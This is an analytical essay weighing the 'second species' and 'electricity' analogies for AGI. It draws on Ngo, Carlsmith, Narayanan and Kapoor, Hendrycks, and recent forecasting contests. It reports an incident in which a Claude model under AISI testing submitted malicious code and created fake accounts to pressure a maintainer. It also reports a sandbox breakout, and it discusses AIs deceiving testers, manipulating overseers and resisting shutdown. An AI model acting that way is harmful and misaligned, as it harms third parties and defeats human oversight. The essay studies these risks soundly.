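# Is AGI More Like a Second Species or Like Electricity? The Two Analogies and the Concepts Between Them

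## The two analogies and what an analogy can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. People who plan for its arrival tend to compare it to either a second intelligent species or electricity. A second species could compete with humans for control of the planet. Electricity changed nearly every industry over several decades while people continued to own and run it.

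The two analogies suggest different preparations. A government that expects a rival will ask whether it can prevent that rival from arising, or contain it, and may think it has only one chance to succeed. A government that expects something like a power grid will think about training, safety standards, competition law and who gets the new wealth. A course page at Aalborg University tells students that Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a "normal" technology, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

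### The electricity view and the species view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They count both as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They object that hopeful and fearful forecasts alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species". In their view, inventing AI methods, building products and getting people and firms to adopt those products happen at different speeds. The economy changes only with adoption, so they expect the large effects to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect people and organisations to stay in control and supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as the median outcome, without probabilities, and decline to say what comes after it.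 They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds the opposite view of the most advanced AI. In an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), Tegmark said that people should regard superintelligent AI as a new species and not merely as a tool. He defines a species as something that can maintain its own complexity and make copies of itself. Software can already copy itself, and robots that surpassed humans mentally and physically could also clear land, build factories and manufacture more robots. Humans would then live at the discretion of the machines, as animals now live at the discretion of humans.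 People keep horses because they are useful or because they like them, and destroy ants that get in the way. Tegmark imagines a conflict in which machines that don't hate anyone decide to cover California with data centres, and the residents object to losing their houses. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has broken this kind of argument into separate premises, which makes it easier to test.

The two sides are talking about somewhat different machines. Tegmark warns about AI more capable than people, but he favours less capable AI. In a talk covered in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he argued against AGI and for "tool AI" that would help to cure diseases and address climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI far more advanced than today's, but they think superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent. Both sides accept that AI can be a tool, but they disagree about whether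 it would remain one as it grew more capable.

Some of the disagreement is also about words. *AGI* has no settled definition. According to Nextgov, Tegmark uses it to mean AI that is smarter than humans and can perform virtually all tasks. That is close to what most writers call *superintelligence*, AI that is much better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A forecaster could expect a weaker form of AGI soon and doubt that this stronger kind will ever exist. *Agency* is the degree to which a system pursues goals over time and chooses its own steps. A program that translates a sentence on request has very little agency, while a system told to raise a firm's sales has much more if it works on the task for weeks by methods of its own choosing. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users intend. It would be the main question about a second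 species, but it doesn't arise for electricity, which has no aims.

### How an argument by analogy works

Someone who argues by analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. Because the two are alike in some known respects, the arguer concludes that the target plausibly shares a further property of the source. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets might have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun as the Earth does and several have moons.

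In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the properties in such a comparison into three groups. Her example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, is the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both have mass, so mass belongs to the *positive analogy*, the properties they share. Balls have colours and molecules do not, so colour belongs to the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* contains properties that nobody yet knows to be shared or not, such as the way balls and molecules scatter off one another. This group is the most useful to scientists because it gives them hypotheses to test.

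An analogy that holds for the first cases tested can fail for later ones. Niels Bohr's model of the atom succeeded with hydrogen, which has one electron. When physicists applied it to atoms with more electrons, the properties that had been in doubt turned out to be differences, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anyone who reasons from today's AI to AGI faces the same risk.

Counting similarities does not show how strong an analogy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent lines do. Hesse addressed this by requiring a causal link, in the source, between the shared properties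 and the property the arguer wants to carry over. She also ruled out any analogy whose target is known to lack something essential to the source. Under this rule, physicists who modelled heat as a fluid had to abandon the model when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Both conditions are a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and predicted a thirteenth, that metal points would attract lightning too, without knowing of a cause that connected them. And what counts as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed a looser version, which is to find out what the property depends on in the source and then ask whether the same dependence could hold in the target. For electricity, this means asking why it spread slowly and whether AI faces the same obstacles.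 For the species comparison, it means asking what gave humans their power over horses and ants and whether an AI system could have it.

Bartha argues that a good analogy can justify giving a hypothesis a probability too large to ignore, but that further support has to come from evidence about the target. Hesse thought some analogies could confirm a hypothesis, but neither position would let a planner settle the future of AI from the history of power stations or of horses. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests some evidence to look for. If simple trends continue to predict how well AI models perform, and labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, AI is behaving like earlier technologies. It is departing from that pattern if AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, or if institutions are overwhelmed within months.

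### A worked example: AI and nuclear weapons

AI is often compared with nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison. Both technologies have peaceful and harmful uses, both could do society-wide damage, and great powers compete over both. But nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while people use AI throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private firms develop much of it. Makrehchi adds that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

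One unknown is whether governments could control AI by controlling advanced computer chips, as they have tried to control nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. Applying Bartha's question here means looking at why restricting those materials works, to the extent that it does. It works because they are scarce and nobody can build a bomb without them, so the comparison depends on whether advanced AI needs scarce chips to the same degree. Writers most often mention that both technologies are dangerous, which is a reason to want control but doesn't show that this method would achieve it. The ease of copying a model counts against the method, since a limit on chips might slow the training of a new model but do little about one whose weights are already public.

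Hatz finds that many writers use the nuclear case in ways that do not depend on a close likeness. Some borrow its vocabulary of deterrence and stability, and others draw warnings from it. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to cement American dominance. Researchers infer that rivals would likewise distrust an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead. This lesson depends only on both cases involving rivalry between states, so it holds despite nearly all the differences between a warhead and a computer program.

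Some writers choose the nuclear comparison partly for clarity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, grants that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly, but leaves out chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards to keep its argument from fragmenting. This makes the paper easier to read, but a policymaker who sees only one comparison cannot tell which of its lessons another comparison would contradict.

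### Describing, predicting and prescribing

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. Writers on both sides often move from one claim to another, although each needs its own support. Anyone can check the description against existing systems. The prediction requires a reason to think that what is true of those systems will stay true of more capable ones. The prescription also requires a judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement when they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do real harm if AI turned out to be normal. Someone who shared their forecast but feared the less likely outcome more could still prefer the drastic measures.

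People combine the three in unexpected ways. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the description, objecting that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, but says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly opposite reasons. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has called AI a "new kind of digital species", which is nearly Tegmark's phrase. Tegmark uses it to argue against building such a thing, but Suleyman, in the talk that McKay discusses in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, looked forward to AI companions everywhere.

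By contrast, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) recounts in *Etzioni on AI* a debate in which he and Tegmark disagreed about an incident but agreed on policy. That summer, an OpenAI system had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. One side saw rogue AI and the other saw human error, but both agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

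### Whether framings change policy

Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, argues that the choice of analogy shapes policy at every stage, from which inventions attract money to how judges read a statute. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and noted which issues each brings to a policymaker's attention. Calling AI "the new electricity" draws attention to industrial effects, inequality and the balance between capital and labour. The analogy of AI as humanity's "successor" raises the long course of history and the ethics of a world after humans. These two sets of issues don't overlap, so an official who used only one analogy might never consider the issues raised by the other. The two analogies are logically compatible, though, and Maas puts them in different categories, electricity with the analogies about what AI is for and the successor with those about how humans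 relate to it.

Most of the evidence for this influence comes from case histories and legal scholarship. For over a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that the term helped to enlarge the military's role in cybersecurity and bring about US Cyber Command. But an organisation that already wanted a larger role would have had reason to adopt a word that implied one, so the same ambition could explain both the word and the new command. Courts also face a choice of analogy for chatbots, whose makers may escape liability for false statements if judges liken a chatbot to a search engine. Framings can also fail, and although stressing gruesome injuries helped campaigners win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, the same approach was less effective against "killer robots".

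Maas describes one experiment, from 2011, in which participants who read of crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. A majority still favoured law enforcement under both descriptions. A comparison with a species or with electricity might likewise tip a close decision about AI, but the experiment gives little reason to think it would overturn a settled one.

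## The argument that AGI would be a second species

Tegmark compares humans living under superintelligence to horses and ants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier compared them to gorillas in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans descend from the same ancestors, but the human line became far more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves.

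The gorilla problem leaves out motives. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any gorilla, but it has no goals that could lead it to harm one. Humans took the gorillas' forests because humans were more intelligent and wanted timber and farmland. Anyone who reasons from gorillas to AI therefore has to explain what the machines would want and why they would get it.

### Ngo's four premises

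Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, tried to fill in those steps. Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, called the reasoning the "second species argument", because humans might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He defended a fairly cautious version. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he wrote, there is a significant chance that:

1. people will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans;
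2. those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
3. their goals will be misaligned with human goals and will compete with them;
4. the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo concludes his report by arguing that many training environments reward an AI for pursuing goals, and that goals learned on small tasks will sometimes grow in scope. He adds that human desires are complex and that developers have poor tools for shaping an AI's goals. He argues that superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination would then give AIs control, although much depends on how fast AI develops, how closely people can inspect and restrict it, and how well they cooperate.

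Ngo is most confident that AI will become much more intelligent than people, and next most confident that misaligned agents of that kind would gain control. He is less sure that their goals would be misaligned, and least sure that they would have large-scale goals. Each judgement assumes that the earlier premises are true. Ngo concedes that his reasoning about goals may be too anthropomorphic, but he doubts that anyone can predict how a generally intelligent system will behave without some anthropomorphism. Humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence, so a forecaster has to guess at motives.

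Ngo also separates whether the argument is correct from how seriously to take it. He borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. People could doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility and still have good reason to prepare. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to probabilities far below 1%, partly because a figure that low would suggest that the concepts behind the argument were confused.

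### Carlsmith's short and long versions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written both a very short version of the argument and a very long one. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) gives the short version, which he uses when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. He says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and regrets that it leaves out the thought of an AI as a "fellow creature".

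One weakness of the second-species argument is that developers control much of the process that produces an AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out another. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, so greater intelligence is evidently not enough to give one species control over another. Even a lone, uneducated human would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans dominate other animals by working in groups and using knowledge and tools inherited from earlier generations.

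In Bartha's terms, human power over animals depends on accumulated culture as well as on brains, so the comparison holds only if AIs could gain power in a similar way. Ngo thinks they could. He expects three kinds of interaction among AGIs to matter on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence: copying, learning from one another, and improving the process that produces them. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he notes that copying a trained model is very cheap, so the first AGI would soon have many copies. He asks the listener to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists each doing a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year, although they would find it harder to deal with the outside world.

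Ngo does not think that many AGIs would be any safer than one. He argues that copies of the first system will be aligned if and only if the first system is. He would rather align a single system than hope that the interactions of many will turn out well.

Carlsmith's long version, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems and does not rely on the comparison between species. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people and the environment would do for those plans.

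Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that such a system would tend to seek power whatever its objective, because power helps with most objectives. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or outthink the people trying to contain it. He breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

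| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
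| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Changing only the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems, from 40% to 80%, would be enough to raise the product to 10.3%. Someone already certain that people can build APS systems would replace the 65% for that premise with 100%, which gives 7.9% with Carlsmith's other original estimates.

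He asks readers to treat the numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. People may also treat the premises as more independent than they are, because they fail to imagine a world where the earlier ones have come true. Most people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each added premise tends to lower the product. The product is also a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe of this kind even if some premises are false.

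Some reviewers objected that listing the conditions for disaster makes safety look like the default, when one could instead list everything that has to go right. Carlsmith restated the argument that way, and also in a shorter form with three premises. He got about 5% each time, but admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The table is most useful for locating disagreements. If two people's totals differ tenfold, they can use it to find out whether they disagree about the technology, about alignment or about how the world would respond.

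### Superiority and the forecasting test

Ngo is most confident about the premise of superior intelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject it, at least as most people understand it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they defend their original essay's prediction that there are few real-world mental tasks where human limits are severe enough for AI to leave people far behind, as it did in chess. They name two where they expect it will not: forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. In forecasting, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools.

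They reason that a chess program gains a decisive advantage by calculating faster, while forecasting an election takes fairly simple computation. Once a forecaster has good data and training, most of the remaining error is unavoidable. If trained teams are already close to the minimum possible error, no machine can beat them by much.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied that evolution on the savanna did not select for the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology does not set the limit. They argue that people today forecast better than their ancestors did because they have polls, statistics and computers, and that AI will improve human forecasting further. Both sides agree that human power comes from accumulated tools and knowledge, which is why Ngo worries about AIs learning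 from one another. They disagree about whether AI will be one more human tool or will accumulate tools and knowledge of its own.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction platforms. These questions are a harder test than questions about economic or weather data because they often require judgement about one-off events.

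However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was relying on a statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledged grows less reliable over time. The forecasting firm Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast* (2026), objected that the people in that sample had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although teams forecast better than individuals. It also suspects that some AI systems repeat prices from prediction markets. In an earlier study, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. If a system mostly copies the market, its accuracy comes partly from the people who trade there. These objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts.

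In the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, humans and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. In the spring of 2026, humans came first and second and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, and *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that no AI had won the contest before. The Cup has only about fifty questions, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), so winning takes some luck as well as skill.

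A separate Metaculus comparison comes closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because it matches a team of people against a team of machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. This was effectively a tie, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time if the two teams were equally good. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

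None of these results refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams. The contest between teams ended level, and the Cup tests individuals, not teams. ForecastBench uses the old human baseline, and many of its questions are about things like share prices, which have little to do with geopolitics. The results do refute the belief that language models would stay well behind skilled forecasters. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, held that belief in 2025 and has since given it up.

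We would also expect a tie for a while under either theory. If irreducible error sets a ceiling near the level of the best human teams, the bots should reach that level and stop improving, whereas if the ceiling is much higher, they should pass those teams and keep improving. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show which is happening, so the 2027 seasons will be a better test. Before then, the two sides should agree on what the human team may use. If it can consult the best bots, it can adopt their forecasts, and the prediction would hold however good AI became.

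A permanent tie in forecasting would do little damage to the second species argument. Forecasting is one skill, and Carlsmith requires only that AI surpass the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power. Mathematics and engineering might be enough, and de Neufville notes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. AI can also produce far more forecasts than humans at the same accuracy. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can take on new questions far more conveniently.

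A larger group of AIs does not always forecast better, though. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did. This is only weak evidence about how 274 copies of the best bot would perform. An AI planning to gain power would also have to predict what would happen if it took a particular step, and Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the things that researchers still need to test.

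### Agency and misalignment

An AI could be better than people at every task without having goals of its own. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that there will be no strong incentives to build planning systems with strategic awareness, even if people can build them. Collections of specialised programs might do the work instead, with no single part making plans about the world. He is wary of his own intuition that a given task needs an agent, since people could once have thought the same about tasks that simpler programs now perform.

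He still thinks that agents are likely, because planning is useful for much of what people want from AI. Someone who wants a system to run a project for a month will prefer one that can notice a problem and change its plan. Developers might also create these abilities unintentionally as they make AI more sophisticated.

Ngo considers a system more agentic if it is aware of itself, makes plans, judges plans by their consequences, acts coherently, adapts when things change, and takes account of consequences that are far away or far in the future. Most of these traits would be useful in an ordinary office assistant. The second species argument depends heavily on the last one, because an agent that cares only about finishing today's task has little reason to want control of the future.

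An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about both agency and misalignment. While the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

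The fake accounts are evidence of agency in the everyday sense, because they make sense only as part of a plan that depends on how a person will react. But the incident does not show that the model had a large-scale goal of its own, which Ngo's argument requires. A system can deceive people to complete a task and have no further aims once the task is over.

In the institute's replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when the testers told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. When they asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Unless the model disbelieved the testers, its attacks cannot be explained entirely by a failure to realise that a real person was involved. It could state what people would want and still do something else, which is the kind of gap that Ngo's premise about misaligned goals describes.

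Carlsmith himself offers some of the better arguments against this premise, and they explain why he gives only a 40% probability that safe systems will be difficult to build. A system only needs to avoid seeking power in the situations it will actually meet, even if its goals are imperfect, and developers can influence those situations as well as the goals. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot. Companies also have reasons to avoid releasing a dangerous product, including lawsuits, regulation and fear for their own safety, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems.

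Narayanan and Kapoor add in their original essay that nobody would give a system control of anything important until it had proved reliable in less critical work, where a system that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail. This is a good answer to the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. It is a weaker answer to the risk of a system that understands what people want but does it only while it is being tested.

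The newer Claude models in the institute's replays attacked less often, as one would hope if developers were learning to train such conduct away. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from models recognising a test. The replays alone don't show how much. Carlsmith regards deliberate deception as a fairly specific behaviour, since a system must care about being deployed, gain enough from deployment to make pretending worthwhile, and escape detection. He doesn't know how common it will be. Testing is a dependable safeguard only if such deception is rare, or at least easy to detect.

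### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that this would give AI control. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. Suppose an AI is the best financial strategist in the world but can only send recommendations to a manager, who decides which trades to make. The AI is very capable but has very little power. If the manager gives it control of the firm's accounts and stops checking its trades, its power grows enormously, although the AI has not changed.

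On the species view, people will not be able to keep a highly capable AI from becoming powerful, so they need to make sure it is aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main effort into keeping it from becoming powerful. They recommend methods engineers already use for other systems, such as monitoring, audits, fail-safes and giving each program only the access it needs. In their guide they write that controlling AI without aligning it is possible, needs no scientific breakthroughs and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it could not escape them by improving its own design. The comparison of chimpanzees with mice gives their view some support, because chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never came to control them.

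The reply is that many of the outside limits consist of people, and a capable agent could influence people. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might pay them, make them promises, persuade them or threaten them. It could influence politics, lobby against monitoring, or help particular companies and governments that would then protect it. Its copies might coordinate better than any human group. It might also gain most of its power peacefully, by providing services that people were glad to buy. In the example of the financial strategist, the AI could gain control of the accounts without breaking into them. After three years of excellent advice from the AI, the manager might tire of approving every trade and let it trade without approval.

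An agent with long-term aims might behave well as long as misbehavior might be detected. Monitoring would then produce a long record of good conduct, which would reasonably lead people to give the system more access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem to address during development and throughout deployment. They may be right, but the safety of their approach then depends on solving a problem that also troubles alignment researchers.

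Competition is another difficulty. If a safer way of using AI costs more or makes the system less useful, careful firms will lose business to careless ones unless both must meet the same standard. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, which is a recommendation as well as a prediction. External limits will restrain AI only as long as people keep them in place, and some of those people would profit from removing them.

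The July incident lends some support to each side. The model was tested with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. Without internet access, it could not have reached a real project, however inclined it was to attack one. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. But specialists in AI security ran the test, and fake accounts still pressured a real maintainer. If specialists can misjudge how much access is safe, ordinary businesses probably will too.

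Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that such failures would lead to the permanent loss of human control, because the two are so far apart. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is terrible but far short of losing control permanently. After an early failure, people might recall products, pass laws and sign international agreements. They have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans.

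In his interview with Filan, Ngo expected a noticeable build-up to AGI, but thought it could plausibly be shorter than the time governments need to respond. The world took decades to take climate change seriously, he said, and even the coronavirus took months or years to change how people thought. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the build-up further. Ngo also expected AI systems to take over more and more of the thinking in whatever work people gave them. He did not think a stopping point for that process could be built into the technology, and he expected that governments or regulators would have to choose one if people wanted it.

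## Which properties of a species AI systems have

Biologists commonly define a species as a population whose members can breed with one another. No AI system fits that definition, and people who make the comparison have other properties in mind. Members of a species descend from earlier members with variations, reproduce, and survive without anyone looking after them. They may share interests that set them against other species, and many people think some of them deserve moral consideration. AI systems already descend from earlier ones with variations, but none would last long if people stopped running the power stations and replacing the chips.

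### Natural selection among AIs

Ngo's version of the second species argument depends on AIs having large-scale goals. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety reaches a similar conclusion without that premise in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that competition may make natural selection the dominant force in AI development. The most influential AIs would then probably be selfish, whatever their makers intended.

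Natural selection does not require DNA. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which Hendrycks gives in roughly this form:

- individuals differ in their traits (variation);
- later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones (retention);
- some variants spread more than others (differential fitness).

Hendrycks points out that web browsers meet all three conditions. Google Chrome attracted users with features such as tabbed browsing, its rivals imitated it, and Internet Explorer died out. AI models meet them too, since developers offer models that differ, build new ones from the weights, data or designs of old ones, and drop those that customers don't want. AIs can also inherit more than animals can. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built through work, but later models can inherit improvements that earlier ones learned, as *Adapting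 the Process of Adaptation* (2026) notes.

To show how selfish traits could spread, Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and a rival that tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will sometimes win business that the other loses. He also imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other closely integrated into a firm's daily operations. The firm is more likely to switch off the first. After many such decisions, most of the surviving AIs would be hard to switch off, even if none of them wanted to survive. Hendrycks expects the eventual result to resemble an invasive species.

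He defines selfishness broadly, as behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed often counts as selfish. By that standard the power loom was also selfish, and this part of his conclusion would be true of many ordinary technologies. To support the more alarming part, that AIs will deceive people and resist shutdown, he has to show that doing so helps an AI to spread.

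### Who does the selecting

Hendrycks supports Lewontin's conditions with an equation that George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of some trait that an individual has, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. An individual's fitness, w, is its contribution to the next generation relative to the average, so the average of w is always 1. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The last term, E(w Δz), measures transmission. It is the average difference in the trait between parents and their successors, weighted by the parents' fitness.

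Suppose a developer has three variants of a chatbot, each used by a third of its users. The variants differ in how often they give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer.

| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it gives in (z) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Fitness if the developer keeps only the best seller (w) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fitness if the developer keeps only the firmest variant (w) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

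Models A, B and C give in to users 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, an average of 20%. Users enjoy agreement, so C sells best, and the developer drops A and B and builds the next model on C. The covariance between relative fitness w and the rate of giving in z is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages, or (0 × 10 + 0 × 20 + 3 × 30) / 3 − 1 × 20 = 10. If the new model behaves exactly like C, the average rises by 10 points to 30%. If the developer instead trains it to give in 4 points less often than C did, the transmission term is −4, and the average rises only to 26%.

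Customers decided which chatbot to buy, and the developer decided to use sales to choose which one to keep. Neither the customers nor the developer had to want a chatbot that flatters people. If the developer had kept A instead, the covariance would have been −10 and the average would have fallen to 10%.

Competition makes the developer's freedom matter less. Suppose one firm sells A and another sells C, and each starts with half the market. If the firm selling C grows to three quarters of the market, the average rate at which chatbots give in rises from 20% to 25%, even though neither model changed and each firm had full control of its own. Hendrycks argues that people who are nominally in charge often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he thinks it unproductive to distinguish artificial selection, in which people choose, from natural selection.

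Price's equation gives Hendrycks less support than he suggests. It follows from the definitions of its terms, and Gardner stresses that it does not predict what will happen. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is useful to someone still learning what winning means. But the equation cannot show that deceptive AIs will spread, because that depends on whether deception makes an AI fitter, which has to be found out separately. Hendrycks writes that once the basic conditions hold, natural selection is assured and only its intensity is in doubt. Its direction is also in doubt, since the same three chatbots became more flattering under one rule and less flattering under the other.

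### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differential fitness, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders wanted many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, so they killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. This produced dogs that were close to the opposite of selfish. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AIs will undergo natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but then draws conclusions that follow only if the selection is blind.

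Biologists usually decide whether an animal is domesticated by asking who controls its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models easily meet it, because people decide which ones to build and release. People chose to make GPT-5; it did not evolve through competition among slightly different copies of GPT-4. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival models, while evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small, undirected changes within separate lines of descent.

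*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, concluding that nothing in the selection or training of AI would give it a desire for power. People select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive and even sycophantic systems. The chatbots in the example above fit this account, since the bad trait that spread among them was flattery rather than a drive to dominate.

Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and ethics, also compares machines with domestic animals in her book *The New Breed* (2021). People have used oxen to pull ploughs and pigeons to carry messages because these animals could do what people could not. Darling suggests that robots, too, can supplement human abilities instead of replacing them. Working animals also act on their own initiative and sometimes cause harm, and societies have long had rules about when owners must pay for it. Her comparison therefore helps with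 the legal problem of how to hold people responsible for a machine whose actions they did not choose.

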